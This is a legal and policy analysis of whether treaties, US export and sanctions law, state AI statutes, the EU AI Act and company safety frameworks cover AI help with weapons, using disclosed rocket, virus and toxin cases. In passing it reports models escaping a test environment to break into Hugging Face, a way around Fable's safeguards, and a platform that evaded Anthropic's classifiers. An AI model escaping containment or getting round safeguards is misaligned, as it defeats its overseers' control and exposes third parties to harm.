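An AI developer may have no duty to report a person who asks for help with a weapon, but it could still break the law by giving that help. Governments have made rules against the spread of weapons, and of the expertise to build them, for more than fifty years. They wrote these rules with ships, engineers and blueprints in mind, but some of the wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot.

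### Rules between governments

Treaties and UN resolutions bind states rather than companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI have to follow them only where the United States has written them into its own law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Know-how as well as goods? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Nearly 190 states | Yes, it bans assisting any state "in any way" | No inspectors; members can complain to the UN Security Council |
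| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | 193 states | Yes, it bans assisting "anyone", "in any way" | International inspectors |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Yes, including listed technology | National law; a UN committee reviews progress |
| Arms embargo on the Houthis (2015) | All UN members | Yes, including technical assistance and training | National law; a UN sanctions committee |
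| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 governments, by political promise | Yes, including software | Each member's licensing office |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods (1996) | 42 governments, by political promise | Yes, including software | Each member's licensing office |
| Australia Group on chemical and biological items (1985) | 42 countries and the EU, by political promise | Yes | Each member's licensing office |

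All seven cover know-how, so guidance code isn't exempt just because it isn't a physical item. They differ more in which purposes they forbid and whom they leave out.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't ban research on any particular virus, so a state that makes a virus spread more easily to test a vaccine can argue that it is complying. The same experiment would breach the treaty if it were done to make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, and it covers toxins as well as industrial chemicals. Both treaties would therefore apply to the venom and toxin projects that Anthropic disclosed, even if Claude had designed a molecule that no control list mentions. But someone would have to show that the molecule was meant as a weapon,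 and Anthropic doesn't claim to know that.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to have and enforce laws against terrorists and other non-state actors who try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone who assists them. A person who seriously tried to make a biological weapon with ChatGPT's help would be the kind of offender these laws are meant to cover.

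Two of the resolution's definitions exclude most of Anthropic's cases, however. A non-state actor is someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which probably leaves out biologists on government programmes. A missile counts only if it was "specially designed" to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic reports no such payload in Yemen. Even where the resolution applies, it relies on governments to carry it out. Soon after it was adopted, Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) said its effectiveness would largely depend on whether the monitoring committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide.

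The Houthi arms embargo, which the Council imposed in Resolution 2216 and extended to the movement as a whole in 2022, has neither limitation. It requires states to stop their nationals and anyone operating from their territory from supplying the Houthis with arms of any type or with technical assistance related to military activities. Writing guidance software for a Houthi rocket would seem to be technical assistance, whatever the rocket carries. The embargo also binds China and Russia, so a Chinese developer couldn't lawfully give the Houthis the same help.

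### Three clubs with lists

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group are informal groups of exporting countries. Their members agree on lists of sensitive items, write the lists into national law and decide for themselves whether to license each export. Other members can object to a license but can't challenge it in court. Russia belongs to the first two groups. China belongs to none, though it has its own export controls and has promised to follow some of the missile regime's rules.

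The missile regime applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Yemeni group's planned ballistic missile, with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, would meet the range threshold, but Anthropic doesn't give its payload. For the rocket that flew, Anthropic gives neither range nor payload. The regime also controls software specially designed for such systems but exempts software in the public domain, and the group started from a freely available autopilot.

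Much of AI falls outside the lists for a similar reason. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* notes that the algorithms behind modern language models have many uses and are usually open source. Licensing offices can do little to restrict the open-source ones because anyone can download them.

Lists also go out of date. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 entries on the main American list of dangerous agents and toxins, and roughly 150 when export-controlled items are included. It warns that suppliers who check DNA orders against these lists would probably miss a new organism designed by AI, though it says today's systems are far from able to design one. The toxin redesign project suggests the problem may come sooner for toxins, since a small change to a listed molecule could produce one that isn't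 on the list.

### The biological weapons talks in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention has the widest ban but the weakest enforcement. Its members have been trying to strengthen it through a working group since 2022, after two decades of deadlock over verification. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported "modest progress" on the final day of the group's February session.

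According to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), when the next session opened in August, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. The delegates then spent much of the first day reopening paragraphs they had already accepted informally. The United States questioned language about "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any verification to treat all members equally.

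Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of that week, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the text. Only five working days remained. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their development.

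The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. On the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also criticised the convention for having no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science.

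Agreement on the draft would solve only part of this problem. The draft would create a scientific review process and a fund for international cooperation, but on verification it mainly sets out what members should discuss next. Inspections are years away, if they happen at all. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture. But an inspector visiting a laboratory would be unlikely to find out what its scientists had asked a chatbot.

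### What American law forbids

American law matters most for the disclosed cases because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. It has several overlapping rules, which differ in how much a company must know to violate them.

| American rule | What it forbids without permission | Must the provider know? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on listed items | Giving foreigners controlled technical information or help with weapons | Not for civil penalties |
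| "Catch-all" export controls | Exporting even unlisted items for missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes | Yes, unless the government has notified it |
| Terrorism sanctions | Providing services to a listed group | Not for civil penalties |
| Material support law | Giving a designated terrorist organisation services, training or expert advice | Yes |
| Biological weapons statute | Helping a foreign state or organisation to develop a biological weapon | Yes |

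Two sets of regulations control exports. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. They also apply to "technical data", the information needed to design, build or operate a weapon, and to "defense services", which include helping a foreigner with that work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that companies mostly use licences to export items and formal agreements to provide services or transfer larger amounts of data. Both require approval before the help begins, which is hard to apply to an AI model that answers within seconds.

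The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods and technology. According to the legal publication Lawfare, they could require a licence before a company sends someone abroad a technique for modifying a pathogen, or before an AI company's safety testers share a model's dangerous answer with a foreign colleague. Rules meant to prevent proliferation may therefore slow work on making models safer.

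Catch-all controls can apply to items that are on no control list. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* gives the example of a foreign company that wants to pass an American AI model to another firm overseas. If the Commerce Department thinks the model could help develop a missile, it can tell the company that the transfer needs a licence, which the department would probably refuse. Separate rules restrict what American citizens and companies, wherever they are, may do to support missile programmes.

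Sanctions and material support law restrict help based on who receives it rather than what it is. Under sanctions, a company that provides a listed group with any service, even translation, can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. Material support is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The provider must know that the organisation has a terrorist designation or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to help its violence. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the plaintiffs wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution.

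### Public information and innocent providers

Export controls exempt information that is already public, because restricting it would obstruct science without keeping it from anyone. This exemption would normally cover a model's answer that repeats a published textbook.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives three reasons why many other answers might not count as public information. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The ITAR recognise only certain kinds of publication, such as books on sale or in libraries, so information on an ordinary website may be public under the EAR but not under the ITAR. And a private answer to one user isn't itself a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

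Under the ITAR, a company's help with weapons can count as a defence service even if everything it relies on is public. A consultant who uses only library books to fix a foreign army's missile still needs approval. This matters for the Yemeni rocket because the autopilot was public, but the work of adapting it to the group's computer was not.

The need to prove knowledge protects providers from the most serious charges. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a civil claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms. The companies had treated its members like everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. An AI developer could make much the same argument, but it would be somewhat weaker because a model writes new material for each user, while a social network mostly passes on what others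 have written.

Where liability requires knowledge, a developer that never investigates its users is less likely to learn anything that could make it criminally liable. A developer that discovers a terrorist group and keeps the account open to watch it could face more legal risk, even if the police would find the information valuable. Under the catch-all controls, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge, which reduces the advantage of not investigating but doesn't create a duty to read every conversation.

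### Is a model's answer an export?

The case that these rules reach AI help is strongest when a model's answer itself contains controlled information. The export rules define technical data by what it is needed for, not by who or what wrote it, so Just Security's article concludes that they clearly cover AI answers. It describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers only straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test doesn't show that they were correct.

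If such an answer is an export, the foreign user can't be the exporter, because that person receives it. According to Just Security's article, responsibility most plausibly falls on the company that developed the model and gave the user access. Because civil liability is strict, a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

AI developers would find it very difficult to comply with export controls. Deciding whether one piece of information needs a licence can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality, which users can lie about. Blocking everything that might be controlled would make the models much less useful to ordinary engineers. When the article appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had published authoritative guidance on the problem.

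On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

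The concern behind the restrictions was cyberattacks, not missiles or biological weapons. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed only minor weaknesses that other models could find too. On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions four days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

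Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might control: the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), particular dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Export law fits the weights best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. It arguably fits dangerous answers too. It is doubtful that it covers use of the model, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law fell short.

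Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and a Claude user never sees the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, as Chinese companies have done. The essay counters that people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, and Commerce doesn't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

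The essay accepts that an individual answer avoids this problem, since the user plainly receives it. The government would therefore have a stronger legal argument in weapons cases than it had for the Fable order. It would need to show only that a particular piece of code or advice was controlled and reached a foreigner, not that all use of Claude is an export.

### The Yemeni rocket software

The users broke Anthropic's usage policy, but whether they broke international law depends partly on who they were. None of the seven sets of rules makes it illegal for a private group to build a conventional rocket on its own territory. But Resolution 2216 demands that the Houthis stop threatening neighbouring states, including by acquiring surface-to-surface missiles. If the users were Houthis, their programme probably defied that demand. Yemen's internationally recognised government could in theory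 prosecute them, but it doesn't control the north.

Anthropic exposed the group, but under the interpretation in Just Security's article, it may itself have exported technical data without a licence. Claude wrote and tuned some guidance software for a military rocket for foreigners, and the ITAR control that sort of software. Anthropic didn't know what the software was for, though, and tried to block such requests. Nothing public suggests that any agency has accused it of an unlicensed export.

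It is harder to say whether Claude also provided a defence service, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The company that sells MATLAB, the engineering software, doesn't help to design every rocket its customers simulate, because it supplies a general tool and the customers do the engineering. A consultant who wrote a rocket's steering code would clearly be helping to design it. Claude is sold like a general tool, but in Yemen it did much of what such a consultant would have done, including reviewing code and helping to investigate the failed test.

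Sanctions would apply if the users were Houthis or acting for them, but the users haven't been identified. Civil liability for serving a listed group doesn't require knowledge, but the government would have to prove who received the service. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the Harvard essay notes that this exemption protects material that already exists. Code written to order for one customer would be unlikely to qualify.

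A charge of material support looks much weaker. Anthropic says it banned the accounts it linked to the Houthis, and nothing it has disclosed suggests that it knowingly served a terrorist organisation. But if staff had concluded that the users were Houthis and left the accounts open for weeks, prosecutors would want to know why. Anthropic does not say when it first suspected the users or when it banned them.

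The State, Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments could all act against Anthropic, which has offices, money and executives in the United States, but none of them could easily act against the people who fired the rocket. A heavy penalty on Anthropic could make other developers less willing to publish their findings. Companies that discover an export violation often voluntarily report it to the government in return for lenient treatment. Anthropic doesn't say whether it made such a report.

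### The chikungunya application

A breach is much harder to find here. The plan to enhance the virus could have helped develop a vaccine as well as a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work even at a military institute. If the purpose was hostile, the state behind the project would be in breach, assuming it has joined the convention. Resolution 1540 probably doesn't apply to researchers working for their government.

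Another member of the convention could consult the suspected state or complain to the Security Council. But a complaint needs evidence, and permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. Anthropic told some authorities what it had found but did not publicly name the country, so most members don't know which state to ask about.

Anthropic probably broke no export rule over the application, because its classifier blocked every exchange about it and the applicants received nothing. The later editing is less clear, because chikungunya is on the Australia Group's list and the corresponding American one, and information needed to produce a listed virus can require a licence. But correcting a scientist's own description of an experiment adds little technical information. The EAR also exempt research that its authors intend to publish and are free to share, though a military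 institute might restrict publication, and the exemption could then no longer apply.

The catch-all control on biological weapons would apply only if Anthropic knew of a weapons purpose or was aware that one was highly probable. A plan to enhance a virus at a military institute is grounds for suspicion, but it probably doesn't meet that standard. The Commerce Department could remove the uncertainty by naming the institute in a letter to Anthropic and requiring a licence for any dealings with it. Such a letter would be far narrower than the Fable order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent chip exporters letters of this kind about particular Chinese customers.

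Export controls would still be hard to obey. The scientists reached Claude through a platform that hid their location and, later, through partner services that kept no record of their requests. Anthropic couldn't refuse an institute whose name never appeared. Anthropic might not even be the exporter when another company runs the service and deals with the customer. The platform's operator is the clearest offender, since it broke Anthropic's rules repeatedly and on purpose. It may also have committed fraud if it lied to open accounts, but it was probably beyond the reach of American police.

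### Missing rules and unenforced ones

The Moscow procurement manager's case shows how a clear rule can fail. European controls blocked direct supply of the German sensors, and the manager evidently knew this, since the briefings Claude helped write explained how to get around them. A new law against AI-assisted smuggling would ban conduct that was already illegal, when the European authorities needed a tip-off about it.

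Open-weight models leave a larger gap in the rules themselves. If a group downloads a model and runs it on its own computer, no company sends the guidance code across a border and no one can apply for a licence. American export rules also generally exempt software published for anyone to download. The embargo on the Houthis still forbids helping them, but releasing a model to the whole world does not obviously count as helping them.

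International law also leaves states free to build most conventional weapons. If Chinese engineers used Claude to design a torpedo defence or plan radar jamming, China broke no weapons treaty. American controls may have forbidden Anthropic to help, but another country could allow its own developers to give the same help. This gap is mostly deliberate, because few governments would accept a treaty that stopped them from arming themselves.

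Some lawyers think existing American law already covers the dangerous kinds of AI help. It applies to technical information no matter who produces it, its catch-all controls can be applied to unlisted items, and sanctions cover almost any service to a designated group. On this view, agencies mainly need to explain how the rules apply. Just Security's article on AI models' answers recommends guidance that is strict about the most sensitive technologies and more flexible about the rest, since no filter could stop every answer containing controlled information.

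Others think the existing framework is inadequate. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export controls assume separate transfers of an identifiable item between two parties, while a model is continuously available to anyone with access. Rozenshtein argues that Congress would have to set standards and a process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) had already concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing such models would "almost certainly require new legislation".

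These positions concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Existing law can probably be used to punish an American company that knowingly writes missile software for the Houthis. It is much less useful for deciding in advance which answers a company should withhold from an engineer whose identity and purpose it can't see. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, adds that American export controls can't replace agreement with other powers, but doubts that China and Russia want serious talks. Lewis also notes that negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because the same equipment can grow biological agents. Language models have far more uses than brewing tanks, and inspectors would find them much harder to count.

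## Do AI laws and companies' own rules cover weapons misuse?

AI laws cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons much better than conventional weapons such as rockets, drones and bombs. Six of the eleven cases that Anthropic disclosed involve conventional weapons, and none of the six fits the dangers that American state laws define. Neither those laws nor the European Union's clearly requires a developer to report an attempt that caused no harm. Companies' usage policies ban weapons work of every kind, but their safety frameworks, which determine how well a model must be protected before release, cover only a few catastrophic dangers.

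| Rule | Binding? | CBRN weapons | Conventional weapons | Must developers report foiled attempts? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, for mass harm | No | No | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Yes, for mass harm | No | No | Yes, above the same threshold |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is; the code is a voluntary way to comply | Yes | Unclear before harm occurs, yes afterwards | No | Yes, for the most capable |
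| White House accord | No | Standards due in January 2027 | Standards due in January 2027 | No duty announced | Only if a signatory makes them |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | No, none is law | Yes, through model evaluations | Depends on what the regulator tests | FRONTIER covers serious incidents | The government could block dangerous ones |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, for public services in mainland China | If the use is illegal | If the use is illegal | Yes, if the user is breaking the law | Not when people abroad download them |
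| Safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Voluntary, but California can fine a company for breaking its own | Yes, mainly chemical and biological | No | No | Only before release |
| Usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI | By contract with the user | Yes | Yes | No | Almost unenforceable |

### California's two tests

California's law was the first of its kind in the United States. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

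Under *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

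A conventional weapon fails the second test no matter how many people it could kill. If the Yemeni group had finished its ballistic missile with Claude's help and killed 200 people in an apartment block, California's definition would not cover Claude's contribution. The definition would apply if the missile had carried nerve gas and Claude had given expert help with the gas.

The Russian drone swarm comes closest to an exception, because the team wanted drones that could attack people without human approval. But the model on board was small and almost certainly below the computing threshold. Claude was supervised by the people who directed it to write code, and killing an enemy soldier in a war usually isn't murder.

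Most of the poison requests to ChatGPT would probably fail the first test, since a poison that kills one household is far below the 50-person threshold. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could use this exclusion if its model copied a textbook recipe, but less easily if the model gave advice that combined many sources.

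There are good reasons for a narrow definition. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and criminal law and export controls already deal with bombs and missiles. Another argument is that a law for frontier models is a poor fit for drone software, since weaker models can write some of it. Anthropic's strongest models did far better than the open-weight Kimi K3 in the company's simulated flights, which weakens this argument.

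From January 2027, a state department will recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. Its task doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding conventional weapons would probably take a new decision by the legislature.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law uses almost the same words as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise developers. The office can write rules to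 implement the law, but those rules probably couldn't add missiles to a definition that leaves them out.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Its core duties are substantially the same as those in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and large developers must publish a safety framework from 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to neglect its promises about biological weapons, but they will probably do little to prevent models from helping with rocket software if the company has promised nothing about it.

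The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this general approach, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable argument against writing technical safeguards into law, but it is not a reason to require transparency about nerve gas and not about missile guidance.

### When an attempt becomes an incident

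Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Of the four kinds the law lists, only "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" fits a person misusing a model for weapons. The other three are death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

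That wording applies only if harm occurs. If someone built a biological weapon with a model's help and police arrested them before they released it, the model's developer would not have to report it under this part of the law. None of Anthropic's eleven cases would qualify either, so its September publication went well beyond what California required.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A plot in progress does not trigger this deadline unless it already counts as a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same limitation, although its ordinary deadline is 72 hours.

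The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It also counted unauthorised use of a frontier model as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic might therefore have had to report the virologists' platform, though it would still have had to decide whether the research made a mass-casualty weapon more likely. The 2026 amendments replaced the whole text before it took effect. Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and "unauthorised use" was indeed vague. It could have left companies unsure which of thousands of banned accounts to report. But the narrower text removed the only part of the law that might have covered a foiled attempt.

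From January 2027, California will publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. This probably won't provide the totals missing from developers' disclosures, because it will exclude unsuccessful attempts.

### What SB 53 adds to the disclosures

SB 53 gives readers one reason to trust what companies publish about biology. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state can fine large developers that break this rule. The rule would not cover a false statement about a rocket programme, though other laws against deceiving customers or investors might.

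The law also protects employees responsible for critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list doesn't include journalists, so the current and former employees who told The Wall Street Journal about the poison requests probably couldn't have relied on this protection, even if the requests had been dangerous enough to qualify.

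### The EU's wider definition

The European Union's AI Act could more easily apply to conventional weapons. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

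The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security (2025)*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET notes that signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. To help with this, the code lists capabilities that could create such risks, including CBRN capabilities, "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" and the ability to control physical systems.

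A developer could therefore decide that missile or drone software is a systemic risk, but it is not required to. It would have to conclude that the danger is specific to the most advanced models, significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale. The second condition could plausibly be met, since Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea have already disrupted European trade. Drone software that any number of groups could ask for is more likely to meet the third condition than one group's rocket.

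### What the military exclusion means for Claude

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Anthropic would almost certainly still have duties under the Act if a customer used its models to build missiles.

Anthropic offers Claude for general use, so Claude isn't exclusively military. Anthropic's duties apply to the model it puts on the European market, not to each customer's project. The Chinese user's software for planning radar jamming might itself count as a military system, but that would affect only the duties of the people who built or used it, and they were outside the EU anyway. The military exclusion would matter much more for a version of a model that a developer sold only to armed forces.

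Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons, including that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. For conventional weapons, that means relying on treaties that mostly allow states to arm themselves.

A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate among legal scholars, points out that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A military institute that studies a mosquito-borne virus, for example, could be protecting soldiers, civilians or both, so it would be hard to tell whether the Act covers its work. This uncertainty mainly affects the institute, because the developer of a general-purpose model it uses would still have to assess the risk from biological weapons.

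### A bomb counts once someone is hurt

The EU defines reportable AI incidents more broadly than California does. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In draft guidance on a related reporting duty, the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including one person's death, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property.

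The definition has no minimum of 50 casualties and no list of weapons. If a man bombed a clinic in Brussels after a model helped him design the explosive, the developer would probably have to report it. Signatories to the code must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious injury within 15 days. This applies even if they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed. They must also check police and media reports for incidents.

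It would be less clear whether the rule applied if the model had only told the bomber something any search engine would have found. Even as an indirect cause, the model's answer must have contributed to the harm, and it is difficult to prove that a model helped an attacker more than other available sources would have.

Developers don't have to report a foiled attempt on its own. Under the code, it is a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The reporting rules mention near misses only as background for an incident that did happen. For example, a developer reporting a death must eventually include related patterns from its monitoring, which could include data on near misses. The Yemeni rocket test, which apparently failed, would probably be a near miss at most.

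### How strictly Brussels enforces the Act

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

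The AI Office could use these powers to get information that the reporting rules don't cover. For example, it could ask how many accounts a company had banned for work on biological weapons, to assess how well the company manages that risk. It would have a weaker basis for asking about bans for work on rockets, unless the company had identified rockets as a systemic risk.

Officials have sometimes learned about incidents only when the public did. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Cyberattacks are one of the code's four named risks, so the AI Office can hardly count on hearing about misuse in a category the code doesn't name. The office may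 be becoming more active, though. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Why a ban on weapons work isn't a safety framework

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid weapons development, with no exception for conventional weapons. The laws above are built around safety frameworks, which work differently from usage policies. If the laws instead required companies to enforce their usage policies, they would cover all six of Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases.

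A usage policy sets rules for customers, and the usual penalty for breaking them is a ban. It applies to every model, regardless of how well the model can do the forbidden task. Companies also set rules for themselves in a safety framework, which lists certain dangerous capabilities, requires tests for them and specifies the safeguards needed if a model has them. The company is supposed to apply those safeguards before anyone has misused the model.

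If a company finds that its new model can plan virus experiments much better than the last one, its framework may require a classifier, tighter security and outside testing before release. If the company instead finds that the model can steer a drone into a moving car, the finding triggers no threshold in the framework, though the usage policy still forbids customers to ask for that. The company may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with its new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, but it could later remove them without breaking the framework.

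In California, a large developer must publish its framework and can be fined for failing to follow it. It must also publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, which would include a ban on weapons work, but the law sets no separate penalty for enforcing that ban poorly.

Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California's law. It could still have violated the law if Anthropic's framework required classifiers on those platforms after the law took effect in January 2026. A similar gap in the classifiers for rocket software would probably break no California rule.

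Companies also write their own frameworks and can change them. California requires a large developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval. Because a company can be fined for breaking the promises in its framework, it has some reason to promise less. The law limits this by requiring every framework to address catastrophic risks, but these again include CBRN weapons and not conventional ones.

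### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a team with expert members, create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

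Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold, including Opus 5.5 in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November the company concluded that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

These thresholds partly explain why the toxin researchers got so much help. They were trained scientists designing new molecules, which is closer to the danger the higher threshold is meant to address. No model had reached that threshold, so the framework didn't yet require safeguards strong enough for such users. Anthropic could be right that its models add too little to an expert's work to justify those safeguards, but that is hard to test.

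The framework sets no threshold for conventional weapons. Opus 5 did better than the more tightly restricted Mythos models at steering a drone into a vehicle, but that result has no automatic consequence under the framework. Anthropic chose to run those tests and publish the results, and a company could comply with its own framework without running them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its "High" level for biology and chemistry is similar to Anthropic's lower threshold: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. "Critical" includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately as an area for further research. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands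 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far above California's and excludes nearly any conventional weapon a small group could build.

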